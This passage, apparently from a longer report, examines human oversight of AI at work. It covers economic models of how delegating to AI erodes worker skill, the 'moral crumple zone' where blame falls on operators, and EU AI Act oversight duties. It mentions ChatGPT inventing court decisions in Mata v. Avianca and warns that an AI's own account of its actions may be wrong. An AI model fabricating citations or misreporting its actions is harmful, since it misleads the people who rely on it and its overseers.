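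For the last few weeks of the study, the tutors used an interface with six changes. A filter that let them choose which conversations to concentrate on made the work more stimulating, and a way to share conversations with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The study had no comparison group and did not count how many of the AI's mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show that oversight improved. The group was also small and had a light workload, unlike someone who approves an agent's actions all day.

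With the new interface, the tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered. The lecturer used their feedback to update the AI only once during the course, having wanted to check its quality before exposing students to changes based on it. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't compensate when what overseers report doesn't affect what the system does afterwards. An employer would have to act on the corrections and tell the people who made them what changed.

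## Whether employers will pay to keep human skill

Reviewers' corrections are useful only if the reviewers can still tell good work from bad, and maintaining that skill costs money. Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders already saw deskilling and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. A few employers have begun to act, including Shell, which makes early-career employees frame a problem before they use AI on it.

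But an employer can understand the problem and still let skill fade. Three economic models from 2026 show which conditions lead employers to do this. The models use invented numbers, so they can't show how much skill employers will keep.

### A loss worth accepting

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider a manager who decides how much a worker uses AI, when more use raises output now but wears away skill. Let *u* be the intensity of AI use, from 0 to 1, and *S* the worker's skill, which equals what they would produce without AI. Output is

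(1 − *u*) × *S* + (*a* + *b* × *S* − *g* × *u*) × *u*.

The first part is what the worker still does by hand. In the second part, *a* is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and *b* is how much the user's skill adds to the AI's work. The term with *g* makes each further increase in AI use less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards its maximum times (1 − *u*), so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

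Suppose *a*, *b*, *g* and maximum skill are all 1, so a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1 a year. Output then simplifies to *S* + *u* − *u*². Skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year, which closes half of any gap in about 2.3 years. The manager discounts the future at 0.1 a year, which Caosun and Aral match to someone planning a ten-year career.

The manager chooses the level of AI use, *u*, by comparing the immediate gain in output with the future loss. A little more AI use adds 1 − 2*u* to output immediately. It also erodes skill at a rate of 0.3, and each unit of lost skill reduces discounted future output by 1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 units. The future loss is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The manager raises AI use until the immediate gain falls to 0.75, which gives *u* = 0.125.

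Output jumps at once from 1 to about 1.109. Skill then gradually falls to 0.875, and output falls with it. After almost seven years, output drops below 1, the level the worker would have produced without AI, and it eventually settles at about 0.984.

Adopting AI is still rational for the manager. At a discount rate of 0.1, producing 1 a year for ever is worth 10. Producing 0.984 a year for ever is worth 9.84, and the early surplus adds 0.31, for a total of about 10.16. The manager accepts a small permanent loss in exchange for a larger early gain. Caosun and Aral conclude that warning people about skill loss won't prevent it, since this manager has already taken it into account.

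### A manager with a short horizon

A manager who expects to leave the job soon will use more AI. With a discount rate of 0.5, or a horizon of about two years, a unit of lost skill costs only 1 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.25. The cost of more AI use is then 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, and the manager chooses *u* = 0.3125.

| | Discount rate of 0.1 | Discount rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Output at first | 1.109 | 1.215 |
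| Output in the long run | 0.984 | 0.902 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Value to someone who discounts at 0.1 (10 without AI) | 10.16 | 9.80 |

The second manager has probably left by the time output falls below its old level. A worker with a discount rate of 0.1 values this path at about 9.80, compared with 10 without AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap, in which someone else chooses how much AI the worker uses and the worker ends up worse off than without it. With these numbers, the trap occurs when the manager's discount rate exceeds 0.3, which corresponds to a horizon of a little over three years.

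The comparison assumes the worker receives everything they produce. A salaried worker might get none of the early gain and still start their next job with less skill, so their true loss would be larger. Another worker might keep the same pay until retirement and lose nothing. The figure of 9.80 more directly measures what a patient owner of the firm would lose, so shareholders also have a reason to worry about managers with short horizons.

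Workers may also value skill for reasons the employer ignores, such as being able to find another job. Even the patient manager's choice leaves the worker worse off if the skill's value to them outside the job is more than about a sixth of what it adds to output in the job. A software engineer in a city with many employers has more reason to object to losing skill than one in a company town, and more power to do something about it.

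Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' bonuses or promotions to the later skills of the people they supervised, much as shares vest over several years. The firm would have to test those people without AI, because output rises at first whether or not adoption is worthwhile in the long run. Nobody has yet shown that such bonuses work. Caosun and Aral propose randomly giving some managers short-term bonuses and others multi-year ones, then comparing their workers' skills. The experiment would also show whether real managers' horizons are short enough to matter.

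Output can fall even without a short-sighted manager. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model workers who choose their own effort and build skill through it. Better AI makes it easier for them to put in less effort, so average output can fall as assistance improves. Output can also fall without any loss of skill. If the AI is unreliable, workers who ease off because it usually helps will do worse when it fails. An AI that gives more help when it works, but fails just as often, can therefore make people less productive.

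### More reliable AI requires more practice

The AI in Caosun and Aral's model never fails, so the firm values skill only for everyday work. Singh and colleagues consider an AI that sometimes fails, and workers who are less productive than the AI when it works but have to take over when it doesn't. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through these workers, who may do it, check it or handle cases the AI passes on.

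Let *p* be how often the AI fails, *l* how fast workers learn and *e*, in this model, how fast their skill erodes. Workers lose skill on the share of work left to the AI. They gain skill on the share that passes through them, but only in proportion to how often the AI fails. The gain and the loss balance when the workers' share is

*e* / (*l* × *p* + *e*).

Singh and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.5 and an erosion rate of 0.3 in some of their examples. At those rates, workers must be involved in 67% of the work if the AI fails 30% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI gives workers fewer failures to learn from, so they need to be involved in more of the work to encounter enough of them.

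Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the formula to particular occupations and gets 75% for software development and 92% for radiology. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, assumes that the AI fails 30% of the time in software and 10% in radiology. The results are calibrations rather than measurements, and they rest partly on the disputed Polish colonoscopy study. If the radiology figure were even roughly right, a hospital that wanted its AI to save much labour could not rely on everyday work to keep its radiologists skilled, and would have to pay for separate training.

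The firm also has less reason to pay to keep human skill as the AI improves. Singh and colleagues find that if workers can't leave, the firm aims for a minimum level of skill and trains nobody beyond it. In one of their examples, the AI completes half of a standard workload correctly when it works, and will fail 35% of the time in the next period. The firm then aims for enough skill to complete about a quarter of the workload, half of what the AI can do. It routes all the work through people well below that level and none through those well above it, letting their skill erode. If the future failure rate were below about 10% and nothing else changed, the firm would train nobody.

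### Workers who can leave

A firm that pays to maintain a portable skill may lose the benefit to a competitor if its workers change jobs. Suppose a firm spends $300,000 to keep 100 people in practice, and this makes their work worth $500,000 more in total next year. If everyone stays, the firm gains $200,000. If half of them leave for a rival, the firm recovers only $250,000 and loses $50,000, while the rival gets the other $250,000 of benefit without having paid for the practice.

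Becker's argument about training beginners also applies to experienced employees. Like beginners, they could in principle accept lower pay in return for more practice, but they would have to know how fast their skill was fading and expect a later employer to pay for that skill.

Singh and colleagues find that when workers care little about how much a job will teach them, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave, as Becker predicted. But if workers care a lot about learning, training becomes a way to recruit them. Firms in the model pay the market wage for a given level of skill, so they can't use higher salaries to attract people and instead offer work that builds skill. Singh and colleagues report that their main results also hold in simulations where firms can add a bonus.

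Competition for staff changes who gets the training. A firm whose workers can't leave concentrates training on its weakest workers, who are furthest below the minimum. A firm that has to compete for workers may instead concentrate on people who are nearly as good as the AI. Involving them in the work reduces output only slightly, and wages in the model rise faster at higher levels of skill, so a little more skill is worth more to these workers. The weakest workers then get the least practice and would have to rely on the AI most.

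Caosun and Aral find a similar divide for a different reason. When a tool helps weak workers much more than strong ones, the weak workers use it most and lose skill, which gives them even more reason to use it. In one example, where maximum skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 end up with no skill at all, while those who start above it reach 5. Real workers are unlikely to split so cleanly, because they have more than one skill and change how they use their tools. But the example shows that a firm's average skill could hold up even as it loses the workers who would have become its experts.

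Some firms may also train their workers while others free-ride on that training. Singh and colleagues give an example in which two identical firms compete, and one trains its workers fully while the other doesn't train them at all. The free-rider earns 7.732 per worker and the trainer 7.465, because the trained workers are later available to both firms. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example shows that free-riding is possible, but not that it is likely with the systems employers use now.

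Making it harder for workers to leave would not clearly solve the problem. Earlier research by Acemoglu and Pischke found that firms spend more on general training when workers are less mobile, because the firms keep more of the return. But Caosun and Aral point out that workers with fewer outside options also have less reason to protect their skill.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

In Singh and colleagues' model, these workers' skill matters only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan consider a person who works alongside an automated checker and catches some of the errors it misses. A better checker leaves fewer errors for the person to find, so an extra hour of practice prevents less harm. The firm then cuts practice until the last hour is again worth what it costs.

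This explains the example in which staff with an excellent checker did so badly when it failed. Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each bears the full cost of the errors it misses, so none is neglecting skill at someone else's expense.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
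| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After one period without it | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After five periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After ten periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

When the best checker first fails, the staff who have it don't catch many more errors than people with no training for the task, who would catch about 12.6%. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but the periods have no fixed length. Ten periods could be ten weeks or, if each period is a quarter, two and a half years.

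Averaged over the periods when the checker works and when it fails, the organisation with the best checker still misses the fewest errors, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. These averages assume that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, which is far more than most employers would tolerate. During failures alone, the organisation with the best checker misses more errors than the one with the weakest, 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

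A more realistic checker strengthens the average case for delegation. Suppose the checker is unavailable only 1% of the time, in short spells, and staff catch the same shares of errors as in the table. The organisation with the best checker then misses about 1.5% of errors, against 13.3% for the one with the weakest. The weakest checker would be preferable only if an error during an outage did at least about 23 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That seems unlikely for software changes that can wait until the checker is back. It is more plausible for a hospital, where doctors have to treat emergency patients during the outage.

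### The price of a required minimum

A firm can keep its best checker and still keep its staff capable by setting a minimum standard for how well they perform without it. A regulator can also impose such a standard. Gan and Gan estimate the cost of requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails.

Without the requirement, the organisation's combined cost of errors, practice and training is 1.835 per period with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the best. The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. The requirement adds nothing to the first two costs, since those organisations already keep enough skill. It adds 0.106, or about 15%, with the best checker, but the total of 0.807 is still about a third lower than with the middle checker. In this example, the organisation does best to buy the best checker and spend part of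 the saving on practice.

A stricter requirement would cost more. To catch 90% of errors without help, the staff with the middle checker would need about 3.4 times their current skill. Gan and Gan show, in a simpler version of the model, that meeting a given minimum never gets cheaper as the checker improves, and often gets more expensive, so the firms with the best AI would have the most reason to resist a minimum.

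The main advantage of a minimum is that nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail. A firm that minimises its expected costs needs that estimate, but its records may contain no long failure. A minimum also matters more when part of the harm falls on outsiders. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps so little skill that its staff catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails. Staff at an organisation that bears all of the harm catch 50%.

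Keeping skilled staff isn't always the cheapest protection. Gan and Gan accept that a firm may need few or no skilled staff in reserve if it can safely postpone decisions, use a second independent checker, or bring in outside experts in time. Their figures leave out the cost of paying staff to check carefully while the system works, which is a separate problem from keeping them able to check. They also leave out the damage to a whole profession if many firms cut back on practice at once and too few experts remain to train beginners.

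### Does AI use always displace practice?

In all three models, people lose practice when they hand work to AI. Caosun and Aral make the strictest assumption, that any use of AI reduces skill. They acknowledge that this leaves out tools that teach and new skills people may develop while using AI.

The assumption does not hold for all AI use. When the system was down, the customer-support agents who had worked with AI suggestions still did better than they had before using it, and pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers had no detectable loss on a later exam. Aouad and colleagues start more realistically, with a model in which skill depends on how much effort people make. They cite Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers, which fits this view but doesn't prove it.

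There is good evidence that people learn less when AI gives them finished answers, but most of it comes from pupils and from adults learning something new. The evidence on experienced workers is weaker. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study by Ehsan and others, in which cancer specialists became more productive with AI but their judgement gradually declined. But the colonoscopy studies have had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill.

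The long-run loss depends heavily on the assumption that all AI use displaces practice. Suppose that only part of it does, because people still work through the problem the rest of the time. In the example, long-run output then falls below 1 only if that part is more than 80% of AI use with the patient manager, or more than about 62% with the short-sighted one. If half of AI use displaces practice, the patient manager raises AI use to about 0.31, and output settles at about 1.06.

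An employer can influence that percentage. Caosun and Aral suggest having law associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version, and having diagnostic systems explain their reasoning to doctors instead of giving a single recommendation. Drafting first takes time, so a manager focused on short-term results has little reason to require it.

### Does checking correct work teach anything?

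Singh and colleagues' formula also depends on the assumption that if the AI never failed, a worker involved in every case would keep their existing skill but learn nothing new. They offer this as a simplification and examine several alternatives. If people instead learn from working alongside an AI that functions properly, the share of work needed to maintain skill no longer rises with the AI's reliability. With the same learning and erosion rates as before, it stays at 37.5% whether the AI fails 30% of the time or 1%.

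Little direct evidence supports either version. The support agents seem to have learned from reading good suggestions, but they also saw how customers reacted. A programmer who approves a correct change usually hears nothing more about it, so may learn much less. A useful trial would randomly assign experienced reviewers to check work with either many errors or few, then test them all months later without AI.

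The formula also treats very different kinds of involvement as the same. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's answer practises reading scans even when the AI is right, while one who sees the answer first and agrees with it may practise very little. The 92% figure for radiology is therefore probably too high for a hospital that asks its doctors to answer first, but it could be about right for one that asks them only to approve the AI's answer.

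### What happens if the AI keeps improving?

Caosun and Aral hold the AI's quality fixed. Gan and Gan compare better and worse checkers, but each checker stays the same over time. Singh and colleagues allow the AI to improve, but only between two periods. Of the assumptions examined here, a fixed AI has the least support. The patient manager's output takes almost seven years to fall below its old level, and no employer can reasonably expect to be using the same AI by then.

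Suppose the AI's own contribution, *a*, rises from 1 to 1.5. The patient manager then chooses *u* = 0.375, and output settles at about 1.047, higher than without AI. Under the short-sighted manager, output still settles below 1, at about 0.965. But the early gains are large enough that a worker who discounts at 0.1 values the whole path at about 11.05, so the trap disappears.

Skill falls further as the AI improves. Under the patient manager, it settles at 0.625 instead of 0.875, so the worker produces much less when the AI is down. Better AI therefore weakens the claim that delegation will make firms less productive in the long run, but strengthens the claim that they will be unprepared when the AI fails, as Gan and Gan also find.

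But better technology may not always bring better results. Caosun and Aral expect people to question an AI less as they get used to it, so their own skill would add less to its output. AI developers may also lose some of the human work that their models learn from. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, gives the example of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers posted more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014. They posted about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline shows how quickly people can stop producing public knowledge once they can ask a machine, though it began before chatbots and doesn't prove that AI will stop improving, since developers have other sources of data.

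Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff, in which AI covers a growing share of the tasks. In the main projection, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of senior staff. The loss then grows to 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates are speculative because they depend on how quickly AI absorbs what experts know, which nobody has measured. The delay itself is more plausible, because a firm can rely for years on the skills of people it has already trained, and during that time its accounts will show only the savings.

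## Who answers for the errors

A firm that lets its staff's skills decline may see only savings until an error harms a client. Someone then has to answer for the error, and the obvious candidate is the employee whose name is on the work. Blaming that employee is fair only if they could have acted otherwise. They needed to know, or be able to find out, that the output was wrong, and they needed enough time to check it and the authority to stop it.

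Delegation can leave a reviewer formally responsible for an AI's work without the time, information or authority to check it properly. A reviewer who approves two hundred actions an hour has 18 seconds for each. If the AI supplies the only account of what it did, the reviewer can't easily discover that the account is wrong. And if a manager has promised customers same-day decisions, the reviewer may not really be free to reject actions often, even if the software allows it.

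### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its best-known name, the "moral crumple zone". Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes should have supplied more water, but someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room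 showed this.

The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they inferred its level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant but also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

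Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but argues that they acted on wrong information for which other people were responsible. The designers had built a control room that hid the water level. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. In her view, the operators lacked both the information and the authority to put things right.

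Rules can determine in advance that a person will take the blame when an automated system fails. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification doesn't cover a handover that goes badly, so when one does, only the pilot can officially have failed.

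Sometimes the manufacturer gets the blame instead. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed commands too quickly, the machine could deliver a dose while its display showed that it hadn't, so the technician would give another. Plaintiffs and journalists blamed the software. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had found the fault. Operators are easiest to blame in the first few days, before anyone has examined the system. A French court did not convict Air France and Airbus over Flight 447 until 17 years after the crash.

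Elish studied public blame in a few famous accidents, so her work shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. The operator may also deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. Police said the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show. Federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while that software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could have watched the road and braked, so some blame was fair. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, which people do badly.

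### Oversight as an excuse

Lawmakers can create a crumple zone without meaning to, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers on how people should oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies call for, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system. When the system fails, the people who chose it can blame the official who used it.

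In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the technology companies more responsible for the arrest because they had put the system into use.

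Green finds a similar evasion in a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consider a computer's score of the risk a defendant posed, as long as they kept their own discretion. That condition reassured the court but did not make the scores more accurate. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use scores that may not change any.

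To prevent rubber-stamping, some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This can backfire when the algorithm is good. Suppose an AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and officials feel they must overrule it in 50 to prove they are paying attention. Even if they find all ten errors, they will also change 40 correct answers.

Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A private employer has no equivalent public to seek approval from, but it could still test whether its reviewers catch errors before relying on them.

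His view that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too sweeping. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results. But his argument about blame doesn't depend on that view, because he thinks that even oversight that worked well would let agency leaders and suppliers avoid responsibility for their own decisions.

### When the person who signs should answer

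People who have to answer for errors have a reason to look for them, and taking their names off the work would remove that reason. In some experiments, people relied on a machine less blindly when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

A penalty for missing an error works much like a reward for catching one. The $10 check that required a $1,000 reward when 1% of outputs were wrong would require a $1,000 penalty, or $5,000 if the firm traces only one missed error in five back to the reviewer. The threat of losing a job could easily be worth that much. But a penalty doesn't give a reviewer more than the 18 seconds available for each action, and a reviewer who can't check properly or refuse to sign may reject anything that looks unusual.

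The case for holding the person responsible is clear when lawyers file invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One had used ChatGPT for the research, and the other had signed the brief without reading the cases. They stood by the citations even after the airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but the court's rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

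The lawyers met all three conditions for fair blame. They knew how to look up a case, could have done it in minutes, and could have withdrawn the brief. Other lawyers have since filed invented citations, so the threat of a fine doesn't deter everyone.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, apply the same principle to software. Under the project's rules for AI coding assistants, the person who submits AI-written code must review it, make sure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code.

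This rule is fair because submitters can choose not to send in code they don't understand. It would be less fair at the company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. An engineer there who signed only what they had read properly might miss a target they did not set.

### What the law requires

The oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act are meant to ensure that overseers can do their job. They apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk based on their use. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Most AI that writes code or drafts contracts is probably not high-risk, so these duties would not protect the people who review its work.

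Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule that output and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But this rule doesn't apply to police use where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so it might not prevent an arrest like the one in Detroit.

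The organisation that uses the system has separate duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use could create certain risks, and it must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs could help establish who was at fault before the public blames the operator.

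Competence and training address the overseer's need for knowledge, and Article 26 names authority explicitly. Neither article mentions time, although "support" could include it.

Gan and Gan also point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could still cope if part of the system became unavailable. "Necessary competence" could reasonably be read as a continuing duty, which an overseer whose skill has faded would no longer meet. But the Act doesn't require minimum hours of practice or an annual test, both of which American rules require for reactor operators. IAPP reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The duty on automation bias is also weak protection, because training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

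Employers don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet, because the European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The delay is supposed to give developers, manufacturers and regulators more time to prepare. Employers could use the time to find out how well their overseers work without the AI.

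California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone addresses only whether a person takes part in the decision. The value of such a rule depends on what that person has to do. A manager who approves a list of dismissals in one minute has taken part, and is now also the person to blame if the list is wrong.

### The reviewer, the employer or the supplier

One way to decide who should pay for an error is to ask who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, 200 of them on a new form that its AI starts misreading.

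- The reviewers could catch the errors by checking every claim more carefully. At $5 a claim, this would cost $50,000 a month.
- The insurer could send the new forms straight to its staff. At $20 a claim, this would cost $4,000 a month.
- The AI's supplier could spend $30,000 once to make the system set aside forms it doesn't recognise. If 50 insurers use the system, this comes to $600 each.

If only the reviewers answer for the errors, the insurer and the supplier have little reason to consider the cheaper remedies.

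| Who pays for the error | What they have reason to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Check carefully and refuse to sign what they can't judge | Doesn't set the workload or choose the system |
| The employer | Allow enough time, keep staff in practice and limit risky uses | May not know how the AI fails |
| The supplier | Reduce errors, warn about limits and make the AI's actions easy to inspect | Doesn't control how each customer uses the AI |

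The employer is usually the best party to hold liable first, because it chooses the arrangement, sets the pace and decides how much practice people get. Liability also gives the employer a reason to preserve skill. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that bears more of the harm from errors keeps its staff better prepared. But even an organisation that bears all of the harm may let practice lapse if its checker is very good, so a minimum skill requirement may be needed alongside liability.

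An employer that has paid for an error can still discipline the reviewer, but it should have to show that the reviewer had the information, time and authority to prevent the error. If it can't, the fault is in how it organised the work.

Mitchell and colleagues note that AI products tell users to double-check for mistakes but give them almost none of the tools they need to do this effectively. A supplier that had to pay for some errors would have more reason to build those tools. But the supplier of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use. If it had to pay for every error, it might raise its prices or withdraw from legal and medical work, which would hurt people who can't get a lawyer or a doctor.

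It makes more sense to hold the supplier liable for defects and for limits it knew about but did not disclose, and the employer for using the AI on unsuitable work or with too little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want developers to build interfaces that help people follow what an agent is doing, and employers to train overseers, rotate them and keep up their skills. The shares of liability should be clear in advance because of what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, cited by Elish, calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

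### Liability as a sign of skill

Accepting liability can also show clients that a firm still has skilled people. When AI makes everyone's work look good, a client can't tell from a polished report whether anyone at the firm could have caught a mistake in it. Bauer cites Galdin and Silbert's (2025) study of an online labour market where, after language models arrived, written applications almost stopped predicting who would complete a job successfully. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

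Bauer argues that a promise to pay for errors can still separate good firms from bad ones, because it costs a skilled firm less. Let *p* be how often the AI fails, *r* the share of those failures that the firm's staff put right, *q* the chance that the client can prove a remaining failure, and *D* what the firm then has to pay. The expected cost of the promise per job is

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *q* × *D*.

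Suppose the AI fails in 10% of jobs, clients can prove half of the failures that staff miss, and a firm promises to pay €50,000 for each one they prove. A firm whose staff fix 80% of the AI's failures expects to pay €500 per job, and one whose staff fix only 20% expects to pay €2,000. If clients will pay €1,000 more for a job with this promise, the skilled firm gains €500 per job by making it, while the other firm would lose €1,000. Clients can therefore infer that a firm that makes the promise has kept its skill.

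A client who can prove only half of all failures must be paid twice the actual loss for each proven one to break even, but some courts treat payments far above the loss as penalties and refuse to enforce them. Bauer assumes that American business contracts allow no more than the loss itself, and that English law allows about three times the loss, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 4. He tests five occupations in each country, and the promise can fully make up for unprovable failures in only two of the ten cases, British software development and British auditing. In British radiology and legal research, the law would allow a large enough promise, but the firms could not afford to pay it. These figures illustrate the model and don't measure real contracts.

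The firm must also bear the cost itself. Britain's National Health Service pools the cost of clinical negligence claims and, according to Bauer, does not charge each provider based on its own record. A hospital that accepts liability under such a scheme therefore reveals nothing about its doctors' skill. Where the law limits payments, Bauer suggests that firms should make failures easier to prove, for instance by keeping detailed logs and agreeing in advance what counts as acceptable work.

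The signal also has a weakness that doesn't appear in Bauer's example, which assumes that every firm's AI fails at the same rate. A firm with a better AI can make the same promise cheaply without skilled staff. If its AI fails in only 2% of jobs and its staff correct 20% of those failures, the promise costs it €400 per job, less than the skilled firm's €500. The client learns that errors will be rare while the AI is running, but not whether anyone at the firm could do the work during an outage. To find that out, the client could ask how the firm's staff performed on a recent test without the AI.
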